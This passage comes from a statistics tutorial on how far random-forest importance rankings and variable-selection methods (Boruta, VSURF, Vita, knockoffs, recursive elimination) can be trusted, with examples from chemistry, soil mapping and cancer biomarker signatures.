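With these lessons in mind, the Princeton group went back to the palladium data in *Predicting Reaction Yields via Supervised Learning* (Żurański, Martinez Alvarado and colleagues, 2021). They left out one additive at a time, trained on the other 21 and predicted all the reactions with the missing one. They compared seven algorithms with two baselines. One was a forest trained on random descriptors, and the other was the average yield of training reactions with the same halide, ligand and base.

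Only the random forest with chemical descriptors did significantly better than both baselines. But its advantage over the forest with random descriptors was 2–6% (95% confidence interval), which Żurański and colleagues considered too small to make the model more useful for prediction. The typical error ranged from 5 percentage points for some additives to 25 for others.

They ran the same comparison on another of the group's data sets, which covers 740 reactions that replace the alcohol group in 37 different alcohols with fluorine. All nine models, including both baselines, performed about equally well on alcohols left out of training (p = 0.8). A forest would still have ranked the chemical descriptors, and a reader could not have told from the ranking that the descriptors added no detectable information about new alcohols.

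For the palladium reactions, the group tried to explain the small advantage. They replaced selected descriptors with random numbers, retrained the models and measured how much worse the predictions became for unseen additives. Replacing all the additive descriptors made the predictions significantly worse, but replacing all those of any other ingredient did not. Even the additive descriptors had small and mostly insignificant effects when replaced one at a time, partly because correlated descriptors can stand in for one another. The descriptors of carbon 3 scored highest, led by its NMR shift.

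This score depends on how the test reactions are chosen as well as on the chemistry. When only the additive is new, the training data already include every halide, so arbitrary labels for the halides work as well as their chemical descriptors. Testing which properties of a halide matter would require leaving some halides out of the training data. Other models of the same reactions can also rank the descriptors differently. *MetaRF* (2022), which adapts a forest to new reactions using a few examples, ranked two halide descriptors above the additive's carbon 3 shift, which came third.

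### One bond behind the top descriptor

Żurański and colleagues then drew a partial dependence curve for the carbon 3 shift. The predicted yield jumped at a shift of about 150 parts per million rather than changing gradually. Most additives below that value have a hydrogen atom on carbon 3, while those above it have another group there. So the forest's top descriptor, though continuous, worked largely as a yes-or-no marker for whether carbon 3 is bonded to hydrogen.

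The jump in the curve is also in a surprising direction, with larger shifts going with higher yields. You might expect lower yields, because the additive with the larger shift in the 2018 experiment was the one that reacted with palladium. An importance score has no sign, so the 2018 ranking was compatible with either pattern.

The new finding led to a more detailed hypothesis that after palladium inserts into the nitrogen–oxygen bond, a hydrogen atom on carbon 3 can come off, and the ring opens and rearranges into a different compound. This keeps the first step of the 2018 mechanism but adds a second, which only some of the additives can undergo. The group already knew that the isoxazoles did not rearrange without palladium, even when heated. When they added the compound that one of the additives would turn into, it severely inhibited the reaction.

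The table separates the findings by the evidence for them.

| Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The choice of additive affects the yield | The design combined every additive with the same halides, ligands and bases |
| Chemical descriptors help slightly in predicting the effect of a new additive | Comparison with random descriptors |
| Carbon 3 is a good place to look for the reason | Ranking and partial dependence curve |
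| Palladium can insert into an isoxazole's nitrogen–oxygen bond | Spectroscopy on a mixture of the two |
| The rearranged form of one additive inhibits the reaction | Adding that compound to the reaction |
| Whether the palladium adduct or the rearranged compound does most of the harm | Unresolved in 2021 |

The ranking helped by narrowing the search from 120 descriptors to one position on a ring, but it did not show which bond palladium attacks or which compound harms the reaction. Żurański and colleagues point out that the curve did not explicitly suggest the rearranged compound, and that chemists might have identified it without a model.

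The chemists decided which additive went into which reaction, so the original experiment supports causal claims about additives, but not about their descriptors. Replacing one isoxazole with another changes the NMR shift, the charges and the orbital energies all at once. With 22 additives, many combinations of these properties would fit the yields about equally well, and running more reactions with the same additives would not help to choose between them. Choosing would require new molecules that differ in one respect, such as pairs with and without the hydrogen on carbon 3.

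### Portraits that predict soil

Ecologists and soil scientists have run a similar control with pictures. Fourcade, Besnard and Secondi (2018), in *Paintings predict the distribution of species*, modeled where 509 European species live, using either real climate and terrain data or meaningless predictors made from paintings. A painting laid over a map gives every location a color value, which a model can use as it would a temperature.

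They judged the models by two standard measures, the area under the curve and the true skill statistic. The area under the curve is the probability that a model ranks a random site where the species occurs above a random comparison site. The true skill statistic is the share of occurrence sites the model classifies correctly plus the share of comparison sites it classifies correctly, minus 1. Most of the models based on paintings counted as good, and some scored better than models with real environmental data.

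Wadoux, Samuel-Rosa and colleagues (2019), in *A note on knowledge discovery and machine learning in digital soil mapping*, did the same with a random forest and also published its importance ranking. They took a map of topsoil organic carbon, 200 kilometers on each side, and cropped it to the shape of the ancient continent Pangaea. The predictors were 41 portrait photographs, mostly of scientists who apply statistics to soil, stretched over the same area. They trained the forest on 500 random points and tested it on 1,000 others.

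The predictions had a concordance of 0.67 with the true values, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Wadoux and colleagues considered this similar to the accuracy of existing soil maps. The portrait of the soil scientist Alex McBratney had the highest impurity importance, at 21,645. Charles Darwin's portrait was in the top 20, and the statistician Georges Matheron's ranked last of the 41, at 4,775.

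The carbon values came from a map made by a machine learning model. Carbon probably varies more smoothly on such a map than in real soil, which would make it easier to predict. But the ranking looks just like those that soil scientists interpret, with a clear leader and a steady decline, so a gap of more than four to one between the first and last predictors is not evidence that the first one means anything.

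Behrens and Viscarra Rossel (2020), in *On the interpretability of predictors in spatial data science*, explained why portraits can predict soil. Neighboring points usually have similar soil, as neighboring points in a photograph usually have similar brightness. A combination of brightness values from several portraits can therefore identify roughly where a point is, much as random numbers identified molecules. The forest then predicts that the point's soil resembles the soil at nearby training points.

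To test this explanation, they generated artificial random patterns and varied the distance over which neighboring values stay similar. They used 100 patterns at a time to predict zinc in a Dutch floodplain, silt in a German wine region and clay in a Brazilian sugarcane area, with forests of 2,000 trees. The forests predicted best when this distance was similar in the patterns and the soil, and poorly when it was much shorter in the patterns. A photograph of finely woven fabric should therefore predict soil properties less accurately than a photograph of a face.

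Real predictors can also predict well because they indicate location. Behrens and Viscarra Rossel found that forests given little more than coordinates and distances to the corners of the study area generally predicted better than forests given terrain measurements that vary on a scale short enough to interpret. Average rainfall that changes slowly across a region might rank first because it affects the soil, or because it indicates how far east each point lies.

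### Leaving out whole groups

For both molecules and maps, the remedy is to test the model on cases that it can't recognize. For a map, this means leaving out whole regions. Fourcade and colleagues found that the painting models were easier to distinguish from the real ones, on average, when the test sites were far from the training sites. For patients, it could mean leaving out whole hospitals. More generally, in *Adversarial Controls for Scientific Machine Learning*, Chuang and Keiser urge researchers to design controls that a model should fail if it relies on artifacts.

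The problem is also common outside chemistry and ecology. Randomly splitting related cases between training and test data is one form of *leakage*, in which a model looks more accurate than it is because it was given information it would not have in real use. Kapoor and Narayanan found that leakage affected at least 294 studies in 17 fields. When they corrected it in studies predicting civil wars, complex machine learning models no longer did better than older statistical methods.

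Chemists have since made harder tests routine. *Uni-Mol3* (2025), which presents a model trained on a large collection of reactions, uses the palladium data as a benchmark with four test sets of additives left out of training. Better models are still less accurate on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones. In *RxnPFN*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a pretrained neural network to predict how strongly 15,226 published reactions favored one mirror-image product over the other. The network explained 86% of the variance in their main test, compared with 81% for the best tree-based model, but its accuracy fell when they withheld whole families of ligands or whole publications from training.

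Their work also shows leakage that testing on left-out groups would probably miss. For reactions that add hydrogen to a carbon–carbon double bond, the model identified the favored mirror image correctly in 96.9% of cases when its inputs included the recorded structure of the product. Without the product's three-dimensional arrangement, the figure fell to 89.7%. Chemists want to predict that arrangement and don't know it before running the reaction. The arrangement would be just as informative for a new family of ligands, so a forest could rank it first and still pass every test on unseen groups.

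## How should importances be used to select variables?

A ranking orders all the predictors but doesn't show where the useful ones end. A biologist with 5,000 gene measurements has to cut the list before planning experiments, and where to cut depends on what the shorter list is for.

### Two aims, two lists

Díaz-Uriarte and Alvarez de Andrés (2006), in *Gene selection and classification of microarray data using random forest*, distinguish two aims of gene selection. A hospital that wants a diagnostic test needs the smallest set of genes that predicts well. A researcher who wants to know which genes are involved in a disease needs every relevant gene, including genes that carry the same information as each other. Kursa and Rudnicki (2010), in *Feature Selection with the Boruta Package*, call these the *minimal-optimal* and *all-relevant* problems.

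An example with three predictors shows the difference. Suppose $Y = X_1 + X_3$, where $X_1$ and $X_3$ are independent, and $X_2$ has a correlation of 0.9 with $X_1$ but adds no information about $Y$ once you know $X_1$. All three predictors are normally distributed with variance 1.

| Predictors in the model | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 50% |
| $X_2$ | 40.5% |
| $X_3$ | 50% |
| $X_2$ and $X_3$ | 90.5% |
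| $X_1$ and $X_3$ | 100% |
| All three | 100% |

The smallest set that predicts perfectly is $X_1$ and $X_3$. The all-relevant list also includes $X_2$, which explains 40.5% of the variance by itself. A diagnostic test can leave out $X_2$ without losing accuracy, but leaving it out could mislead a study of mechanisms, because $X_2$ might be the gene that switches $X_1$ on. In a small, noisy sample, the shorter list could also include $X_2$ instead of $X_1$.

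The same choice arises with brain scans. Genuer, Poggi and Tuleau-Malot (2015), in *VSURF*, point out that a stimulus activates whole regions of the brain, each contributing many correlated measurements. A few of these measurements can predict the stimulus, but mapping the regions requires all of them.

Prediction error alone can't produce the all-relevant list. Kursa and Rudnicki note that a predictor matters if removing it lowers accuracy, but may still be relevant if accuracy stays the same. $X_2$ is an example of the second case.

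### Recursive elimination

Recursive elimination looks for a small set. Díaz-Uriarte and Alvarez de Andrés's version, which they released as the R package varSelRF, has four steps:

1. Grow a forest on all the genes and rank them by permutation importance.
2. Drop the lowest-ranked 20% and grow a new forest on the rest.
3. Keep dropping 20% of the remaining genes until very few are left, and record each forest's out-of-bag error.
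4. Choose the smallest set whose error is within one standard error of the lowest.

The algorithm ranks the genes only once because earlier researchers had reported severe overfitting when they recalculated the ranking at every step. But when two strong genes are correlated, dilution can lower both in the ranking, and an algorithm that never updates the ranking could drop them both.

Díaz-Uriarte and Alvarez de Andrés tested the method on nine gene expression data sets. It usually selected fewer than 50 genes, and only two for leukemia, with error rates mostly comparable to those of a forest with all the genes. But when they repeated the selection on bootstrap samples, the genes first selected rarely appeared in more than half of the new lists. They warn that this instability casts doubt on biological interpretations of a single list.

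In simulated data where no gene was related to the response, the method selected many more genes than when there was a signal, so a long list of selected genes is not evidence that many genes are relevant.

### VSURF

Genuer and colleagues' R package VSURF returns two lists, one for interpretation and one for prediction.

1. **Thresholding.** The algorithm grows 50 forests, averages each predictor's permutation importance and ranks the predictors. The scores of useless predictors vary little between forests. The algorithm estimates this variation from the scores' standard deviations and drops every predictor whose average importance is below it.
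2. **Interpretation.** It grows forests on the top predictor, the top two, the top three and so on. It keeps the smallest set whose out-of-bag error is within one standard deviation of the lowest.
3. **Prediction.** It goes through that set in order and adds a predictor only if the error falls by more than a threshold. The threshold is the average change in error from adding the predictors that step 2 left out.

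Genuer and colleagues demonstrate the package on 100 simulated cases with 200 predictors, six of which are related to the response. The first three of these six separate the two classes in 70% of cases, and the other three do so in the remaining 30%. The thresholding step kept 36 predictors, the interpretation step kept four and the prediction step kept three.

The interpretation list is supposed to include redundant predictors, but in this example it missed at least two of the six real ones because VSURF builds both lists by minimizing prediction error. Genuer and colleagues admit that this can make the distinction between them confusing. A scientist who wants every relevant predictor would need a different criterion.

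### Boruta

Boruta, named after a Slavic forest god, compares predictors with *shadow variables*, which are shuffled copies like those in Nembrini and colleagues' correction. A shadow can only score well by chance. The main steps are:

1. Add a shadow of every predictor to the data.
2. Grow a forest on the real predictors and the shadows. Divide each variable's permutation importance by its standard deviation across trees.
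3. Give a hit to every real predictor that scores higher than the best shadow.
4. Shuffle the shadows again and repeat, counting each predictor's hits.
5. Confirm predictors with significantly more hits than expected and remove those with significantly fewer. Continue until no undecided predictors are left or the number of runs reaches a limit.

*Development of a diagnostic predictive model for determining child stunting in Malawi* describes the test as a series of coin flips. A predictor exactly as good as the best shadow should get a hit in half of the runs, and the probability of it getting 16 or more hits in 20 runs is only 0.6%.

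Kursa and Rudnicki tested Boruta on Madelon, an artificial data set with 2,000 cases and 500 predictors. Five predictors are coordinates that determine the class, 15 are random combinations of those five, and 480 are noise. Boruta confirmed all 20 relevant predictors and rejected all 480 noise predictors. But its list doesn't separate the five coordinates from the 15 combinations, so a scientist would still have to find out which predictors determine the class.

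They also split the data into training and test cases ten times. Using only the confirmed predictors lowered the forest's average test error from 29% to 10%. Taking the same number of predictors from the top of an ordinary forest's ranking worked about equally well, so Boruta's advantage here is that it determines how many predictors to keep.

The repeated runs remove the effect of chance in any one forest or shuffle, but they all use the same cases. If an irrelevant predictor happens to be associated with the response in those cases, it has the same advantage in every run. More runs can then strengthen Boruta's statistical evidence for a false result.

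Some chemical engineers use a simpler version of the idea. *All you need is noise* (Vallerio, del Rio Chanona and Navarro-Brull, 2026) uses columns of random numbers as the cutoff. It takes sensor data from a distillation column and simulates the yield from flow, temperature and change in pressure. Only flow and temperature consistently outranked the noise in all three types of model tested, so a noise cutoff can miss a real influence. When Vallerio and colleagues shuffled the yield, the noise columns moved to the top of the ranking, which is a useful warning that the data contain no signal.

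### Tests that attach p-values to scores

Shuffling the response while leaving the predictors alone also shows what scores chance produces, and it preserves the correlations between predictors. *Evaluation of variable selection methods for random forests and omics data sets* (Degenhardt, Seifert and Szymczak, 2017) describes two versions of this method. The basic version grows a new forest for each shuffle and compares a predictor's real score with its scores on the shuffled data. With 50 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02, which is far too large for testing thousands of genes.

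Altmann and colleagues therefore fit a probability curve, such as a normal distribution, to each predictor's shuffled scores. If these scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.002, a real score of 0.008 is four standard deviations above the average, and the p-value is about 0.00003. This p-value is reliable only if the curve is accurate far beyond the range of the 50 shuffled scores.

Both versions test the null hypothesis that *no* predictor is associated with the response, which is not quite the same as the hypothesis that one particular predictor is irrelevant. When other predictors matter, the real forest's trees differ from those grown on shuffled responses, so an irrelevant predictor's score may vary by a different amount. Its p-value is then only approximate.

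The Vita method, from Janitza and colleagues, computes p-values without shuffling the response. It assumes that most predictors are irrelevant and that their scores scatter symmetrically around zero, so the negative scores show how far chance can move a score in either direction. The method takes all the scores at or below zero, adds their mirror image above zero, and uses the result as the null distribution. A predictor's p-value is the share of this distribution that is at least as high as its own score.

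Vita uses negative scores to estimate the distribution of irrelevant predictors' scores, which assumes that those scores scatter evenly around zero. Out-of-bag scores don't scatter evenly enough, so Vita splits the cases in half, grows a forest on each half, scores it on the other half and averages the two scores. It then tests the null hypothesis that a predictor's score comes from the estimated distribution. The method needs many irrelevant predictors, because a data set with 20 predictors might have no more than two or three negative scores.

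### What beating a shuffled copy shows

A shadow variable is unrelated to both the response and the other predictors, so a predictor can easily have a higher importance than its shadow just by being correlated with a useful predictor. In the three-predictor example, $X_2$ has a correlation of 0.64 with the response and its shadow has a correlation of about zero. $X_2$ therefore easily has the higher importance, even though it adds no predictive information beyond $X_1$.

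A predictor can also beat its shadow without any marginal association, if the forest uses it in combination with other predictors, as in the exclusive-or example. Beating a shadow is evidence of a marginal association or an association given some of the other predictors. It doesn't show that the predictor is necessary, meaning that it adds information beyond what all the others provide together. To test that, you need a copy of the predictor that keeps its relation to the other predictors and loses only its own link to the response.

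| Method | Compares the predictor with | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Boruta | the best shuffled copy | it scores the same as the best shuffled copy |
| Altmann and colleagues | its own scores for shuffled responses | no predictor is associated with the response |
| Vita | a mirror image of the negative scores | its score comes from the distribution of irrelevant scores |
| Conditional tests and knockoffs | copies that keep its relation to the others | it adds no information to all the other predictors |

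### Conditional tests and knockoffs

The *conditional randomization test* draws new copies of $X_j$ the same way conditional permutation importance does. It recalculates the importance score for each copy, and the p-value depends on how many copies score at least as high as the original. In the example, new copies of $X_2$ are just as informative as $X_2$, so the test doesn't select it. Copies of $X_1$ are less informative than $X_1$, so the test selects $X_1$ if there are enough data.

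When an analyst tests thousands of predictors, the p-values need a correction. At a cutoff of 0.05, testing 5,000 irrelevant predictors would produce 250 false selections on average. One correction controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of selections that are false. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, consider this sufficient for most exploratory work, but recommend controlling the chance of even one false selection in studies meant to confirm a result.

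The *knockoff* method, introduced by Rina Foygel Barber and Emmanuel Candès, controls the false discovery rate without p-values. The analyst creates an artificial copy of each predictor, called a knockoff, such that swapping any predictor with its knockoff leaves the joint distribution of the predictors and knockoffs unchanged. The analyst then fits a model to the predictors and knockoffs together. One possible statistic, $W_j$, is the importance of $X_j$ minus that of its knockoff. If $X_j$ adds no information about the response beyond what the other predictors provide, $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative.

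Large negative values therefore show how many large positive ones are likely to be false. For a target rate $q$, the method selects every predictor with $W_j \ge T$, where

$$T = \min\left\{t > 0 : \frac{1 + \text{number of } W_j \le -t}{\text{number of } W_j \ge t} \le q\right\}.$$

Suppose 30 predictors have a $W_j$ of at least 0.5 and two have a $W_j$ of −0.5 or less. The estimated rate is $(1+2)/30 = 10\%$, so the method can select all 30 when $q = 0.1$. Because of the 1 in the numerator, the method must select at least ten predictors or none at this $q$. It is therefore a poor choice when only three or four predictors matter.

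Knockoffs require the joint distribution of the predictors to be known, an assumption called *model-X*, but they need no assumption about how the response depends on the predictors. Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial (*Semi-knockoffs*, 2026) consider model-X reasonable when an experimenter sets the predictors, when the predictors are easier to model than the response, or when there are many cases without a recorded response. If the estimated distribution is wrong, the share of false selections can exceed the target.

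An analyst also can't score a predictor by replacing it with its knockoff in a finished forest and recording the rise in error. Swapping a different predictor with its knockoff would change that score, which breaks the symmetry the guarantee depends on.

### Methods from 2026

Semi-knockoffs work with a fitted model and don't require the full distribution of the predictors. The algorithm makes two altered versions of each predictor, the first by regressing it on the other predictors and the second by regressing it on the other predictors *and the response*. It adds shuffled residuals to both, then compares the model's errors on the two versions. If the predictor adds no information about the response beyond the other predictors, knowing the response doesn't help to reconstruct it, so the model should predict equally well with either version.

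In the example, the response helps to reconstruct $X_1$, because $X_1 = Y - X_3$. The version of $X_1$ made with the response is exact, while the one made without it has errors, so the test detects $X_1$. For $X_2$, the response adds no information beyond $X_1$ and $X_3$, so the two versions have the same distribution. The guarantees are exact if both regressions are correct, but only approximate when the regressions are estimated.

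In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures*, Wen, Ren and Zou (2026) replace a predictor with a constant, such as its average, and measure how much the error rises. This doesn't require a model of the predictors. They calculate the error with the constant on half of the held-out cases and the original error on the other half. The scores of irrelevant predictors then scatter symmetrically around zero, so a cutoff much like the one for knockoffs applies. They draw new halves for each predictor, because otherwise all the irrelevant predictors would have nearly identical scores.

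The false discovery rate approaches its target as the data grow, if the model comes close to the best possible one. But when predictors are correlated, setting one to a constant can create impossible combinations of values, as shuffling does, so a forest could still give $X_2$ a positive score.

A scientist whose p-value is just above the cutoff may decide to collect more data, but ordinary p-values aren't valid when that decision depends on the results so far. *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* (Reyero-Lobo, Meziu and colleagues, 2026) uses *e-values*, which work like a fair bet against the null hypothesis. Suppose the bet starts at 1. Each new patient multiplies it by 1.5 if the model is right with the predictor's real value and wrong with a randomly drawn substitute, and by 0.5 in the opposite case. If the predictor adds nothing, the bet doesn't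 grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The scientist can therefore check after every patient and stop at any time. The method still needs an estimate of the predictor's distribution given the other predictors, and a poor estimate makes false positives more common.

### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval shows how large an importance is and how precisely the data determine it, which a p-value doesn't. But the analyst first has to decide which importance the interval should cover. Burk and colleagues distinguish a predictor's importance in one finished model, in the models that an algorithm would produce from new samples, and in the best possible prediction for the population. An interval for one forest can be narrow even if a forest grown on new patients would rely on different predictors.

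Williamson and colleagues developed confidence intervals for refit importance in the population. The analyst estimates the difference in error between the two models on held-out cases, then adds and subtracts about two standard errors.

This fails when the true importance is zero. The two models' predictions then converge, so the differences between their errors shrink toward zero and the usual normal approximation no longer holds. Williamson and colleagues solve this by evaluating the two models on separate cases, so that chance differences between the cases keep the variance above zero.

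Testing the two models on separate halves of the held-out cases is safer, but it can make the interval much wider. Suppose the noise has variance 1, the predictor's true refit importance is 0.05, and there are 1,000 held-out cases. If both models are tested on all the cases, the standard error is about 0.014 and the interval is roughly 0.05 ± 0.03, which excludes zero. If each model is tested on a separate half, the standard error is about 0.09 and the interval is roughly 0.05 ± 0.18, which includes zero, so a scientist couldn't distinguish this predictor from a useless one.

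### Selecting variables before cross-validation

In cross-validation, an analyst repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. The resulting estimate of the model's performance is fair only if the test cases had no influence on the model, including the choice of predictors.

In a study of 50 patients and 5,000 genes that have nothing to do with their disease, about five genes will by chance have a correlation with the disease of at least 0.45 in absolute value. Together, those five would appear to explain more than half of the variation in the disease. If the analyst selects them using all 50 patients and then cross-validates, the data from every test patient will already have influenced the choice of genes. The model will therefore seem to predict well, even though it would do no better than guessing on new patients.

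According to Kursa and Rudnicki, a 2002 study by Christophe Ambroise and Geoffrey McLachlan showed that selecting variables from purely uninformative predictors can produce a classifier that is 100% accurate on the training data but gives random answers on test data.

Out-of-bag error has the same problem once the analyst has used it to choose predictors. Díaz-Uriarte and Alvarez de Andrés warn that the out-of-bag error of their final set of predictors is too low, and Genuer and colleagues say the same of the errors that VSURF displays. The solution is to repeat the entire selection inside every training set. When Díaz-Uriarte and Alvarez de Andrés did this with bootstrap samples of data with no signal, the estimated error was correctly no lower than the error from always guessing the most common class.

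### How the methods compare

Degenhardt and colleagues compared six variable selection methods for "omics" data, meaning measurements of thousands of genes or other molecules at once. In one simulation, 100 people had 5,000 predictors each. The response depended on three hidden variables, and the predictors included 50 noisy copies of each. Boruta found 79% of the 150 copies and Vita found 62%, but recursive elimination found only 7%. None of the copies affects the response, although the paper calls them "causal". The result therefore shows only how well the methods find associated predictors.

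When none of the 5,000 predictors was related to the response, Vita typically selected none, Boruta selected four or five, and the basic method of shuffling the response selected ten. Ten is about the number expected by chance, because the basic method selected any predictor whose score was higher than in all 500 shuffles, and about one in 501 irrelevant predictors meets that criterion.

The difference between the two aims was even clearer in real data. Degenhardt and colleagues predicted the sex of newborns from chemical marks at 21,761 DNA sites, using two separate groups of babies. Recursive elimination selected two sites in each group, and the two pairs shared no sites. The other methods' lists overlapped by about 85% between groups. Hundreds of sites on the X chromosome differ between the sexes, so almost any pair of them predicts sex well, but a scientist can learn little from one pair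 about how widespread the difference is.

Agreement was lower for breast tumors, where the methods used 12,592 genes to predict whether a tumor has estrogen receptors. When each method was applied to two groups of patients, the genes selected in both groups made up 58% of the shorter list for Vita and 42% for Boruta. All the methods selected *ESR1*, the gene for the receptor. Vita took less than six minutes, Boruta up to two hours, and shuffling the response more than 70 hours. The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because Boruta ran with its default forest settings while the others mostly used larger leaves, and Boruta's selections are sensitive to tree depth.

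O'Connell, Jaeger and colleagues (2025), in *A comparison of random forest variable selection methods for regression modeling*, tested 13 methods on 59 data sets with numerical responses. These data sets were much smaller, with a median of 22 predictors. The table shows average results for some of the methods. $R^2$ is from an ordinary forest on test cases.

| Method | Predictors removed | $R^2$ | Time |
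|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0% | 0.54 | |
| Keep every score above zero | 13% | 0.55 | 0.3 seconds |
| Boruta | 46% | 0.55 | 29 seconds |
| Recursive elimination (caret package) | 47% | 0.58 | 54 minutes |
| Altmann and colleagues | 74% | 0.55 | 5 minutes |
| VSURF | 76% | 0.56 | 4 minutes |

Removing three-quarters of the predictors hardly changed the accuracy, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer one list of predictors over another. Kursa (2014), in *Robustness of Random Forest-based gene selection methods*, had similarly found that four forest-based methods led to equally accurate predictions from gene data but differed substantially in how many genes they selected and how stable their lists were.

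*Truncated Out-of-Bag Probability Gain* (Oh, 2026) introduced TOP-Gain and compared it with 14 other methods on 26 data sets. TOP-Gain adds one predictor at a time, choosing the one that most increases the out-of-bag probability of the correct class, and ignores cases where that probability falls. Accuracy in the table is the area under the curve. Stability measures how similar a method's lists of selected predictors are across training sets, with 1 for identical lists and 0 for the overlap expected by chance.

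| Method | Accuracy | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| TOP-Gain | 0.869 | 0.51 |
| VSURF | 0.866 | 0.72 |
| Impurity importance ranking | 0.862 | 0.85 |
| Permutation importance ranking | 0.862 | 0.52 |
| varSelRF | 0.860 | 0.85 |
| Boruta | 0.845 | 0.83 |

TOP-Gain and VSURF were about equally accurate, but VSURF needed 21 times as much computing on a single processor core. Boruta's accuracy was low partly because the test used only the top 5 to 20 predictors from each method. Boruta deliberately keeps redundant predictors, which take up places on such a short list.

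Differences in test design may explain why varSelRF was highly stable in Oh's study while recursive elimination did poorly in the omics study. Oh compared lists of a fixed length from training sets that shared three-quarters of their cases. In the omics study, Degenhardt and colleagues compared lists of any length from separate groups of people, which is closer to an attempt by another laboratory to replicate a result.

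A stable list of selected variables can also be wrong. Impurity importance was the most stable of the 15 methods, but it is biased toward predictors with many possible split points, and the bias will favor the same predictors in every sample.

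## Can importance rankings identify biomarkers?

A *biomarker* is a measurable feature of the body that indicates whether someone has a disease, how the disease is likely to develop or whether a treatment will help. Examples include the level of a protein in the blood and the activity of a gene in a tumor. A forest's importance ranking can suggest candidate biomarkers, but the evidence a candidate needs depends on how doctors would use it.

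| Use | Question | Must it influence the disease? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic marker | Does this patient have the disease? | no | accuracy in new patients like those a doctor would test |
| Prognostic marker | How will the disease develop? | no | accurate forecasts in new patients |
| Predictive marker | Will this treatment help this patient? | no | a randomized trial in which the treatment's effect differs with the marker |
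| Drug target | Would changing this variable change the disease? | yes | experiments that change it, then a trial of the drug |

Doctors diagnose heart attacks by measuring troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Troponin doesn't cause the heart attack, and removing it from the blood wouldn't save the muscle. BCR-ABL, a fusion of two genes, is a marker of chronic myeloid leukemia but also drives it, and the drug imatinib works by blocking the protein that the fused gene produces. A forest could rank either marker first because both are good predictors, so finding out which one is a drug target takes an experiment.

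### Why lists of marker genes disagree

In 2002, Laura van 't Veer and colleagues ranked genes by how strongly their activity in a breast tumor correlated with whether the cancer spread within five years. The top 70 genes became the basis of a commercial test, MammaPrint. Other groups published their own lists, but the lists had few genes in common. For example, another group's list of 456 genes shared only 17 with a list of 231 from van 't Veer's study.

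Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, ruled out differences in patients and laboratory methods as explanations for this by applying one method to one data set. The data covered 5,852 genes in 96 of van 't Veer's patients. They repeatedly chose 77 patients at random and listed the 70 genes that correlated most with the outcome. Any two groups had at least 58 patients in common, but their lists shared only 33.7 genes on average. With bootstrap samples, which better imitate separate groups of patients, the average fell to 12.2.

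The lists vary so much because many genes predict the outcome about equally well. Ein-Dor and colleagues found 1,234 genes associated with the outcome, at a false discovery rate of 10%. The leading genes had correlations of 0.3 to 0.5, with a random error of about 0.1 in a group of 77 patients. If two genes have true correlations of 0.35 and 0.30, with independent errors of this size, the weaker gene will rank higher in about 36% of groups. When a list includes only 70 of more than a thousand genes, errors like this can change most of the list.

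Ein-Dor and colleagues also went down the ranking 70 genes at a time and trained a classifier on each group. Seven of the lower groups, including the genes ranked 701 to 770, predicted the outcome as well as the top 70 did. When they repeated this with 1,000 different splits of the patients, more than 70% of the splits produced at least one lower group that did as well as the top one. Each test set had only 19 patients, so the comparison couldn't detect small differences in accuracy, but it still undermines the idea that the top 70 are special. NRAS, a known cancer gene, ranked 260th. Ein-Dor and colleagues concluded that researchers looking for drug targets should search the whole list of associated genes instead of the few that a test uses.

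Ranking genes with a random forest has the same problem as ranking them by correlation, because very different sets of genes can predict about equally well. *A robust prognostic signature for hormone-positive node-negative breast cancer* describes sets of 17 and 8 genes for use in a random forest. Both sets share just one gene with the commercial test Oncotype DX and none with MammaPrint, yet the forest predicts about as well as other tests. Its developers conclude that many gene sets would work equally well.

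Predictions from different gene lists agree at much smaller sample sizes than the lists themselves do. Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, combined eight breast cancer data sets with 1,372 samples in total. With 300 samples, the predictions from different lists agreed for 95% of patients, but even lists derived from separate groups of 600 samples overlapped by only 17% on average.

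### Random genes also predict survival

In many cancer studies, researchers argue that a mechanism found in mice or cell cultures matters in patients by showing that a set of genes linked to it, called a *signature*, predicts survival. Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011) tested this argument on 295 breast cancer patients in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*. They began with three signatures that should be unrelated to cancer: the effect of laughter after a meal on blood cells, the location of skin cells on the body, and social defeat in mice. All three were significantly associated with survival.

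Of 1,890 gene sets from across biomedicine, 67% were associated with survival at p < 0.05, compared with 77% of random sets of the same sizes. Of 47 published breast cancer signatures, 28 were not significantly better than random sets of the same size, and 11 were worse than the median random set.

Venet and colleagues traced most of this to proliferation, the rate at which cells divide. Doctors have long known that patients whose breast tumors have many dividing cells have a worse outlook. To measure proliferation, the researchers found the 131 genes whose activity most closely followed that of PCNA, a gene active in dividing cells, across 36 normal tissues. They used the typical activity of these genes in a tumor as its proliferation score. In the breast tumors, 58% of all measured genes correlated with this score. A random set of 100 genes will therefore usually contain dozens that reflect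 cell division, and combining them gives a fairly good measure of it. When Venet and colleagues statistically removed the effect of the proliferation score from every gene's activity, both the published and the random signatures lost almost all of their association with survival.

Removing known cell-division genes from a signature doesn't solve the problem, because many other genes carry the same information. A researcher who wants to show that a particular mechanism matters should compare its signature with random gene sets of the same size, because the usual null hypothesis of no association is too easy to reject.

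*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*, which defends its own signature, objects that the three unrelated signatures had fairly weak effects and that Venet and colleagues tested them on only one group of patients. It adds that a biological signature predicts a direction, such as worse survival when its genes are more active, whereas their test counted associations in either direction. These are reasonable criticisms of the three examples, but when Venet and colleagues repeated the larger test on a second group of patients, 52% of the 1,890 gene sets were still associated with overall survival.

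The problem may be less severe in other cancers. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* reports that only 1,138 of more than 5 million random signatures predicted the outcome in three separate groups of patients, and that none of these did so in a fourth.

### Do different lists reflect one process?

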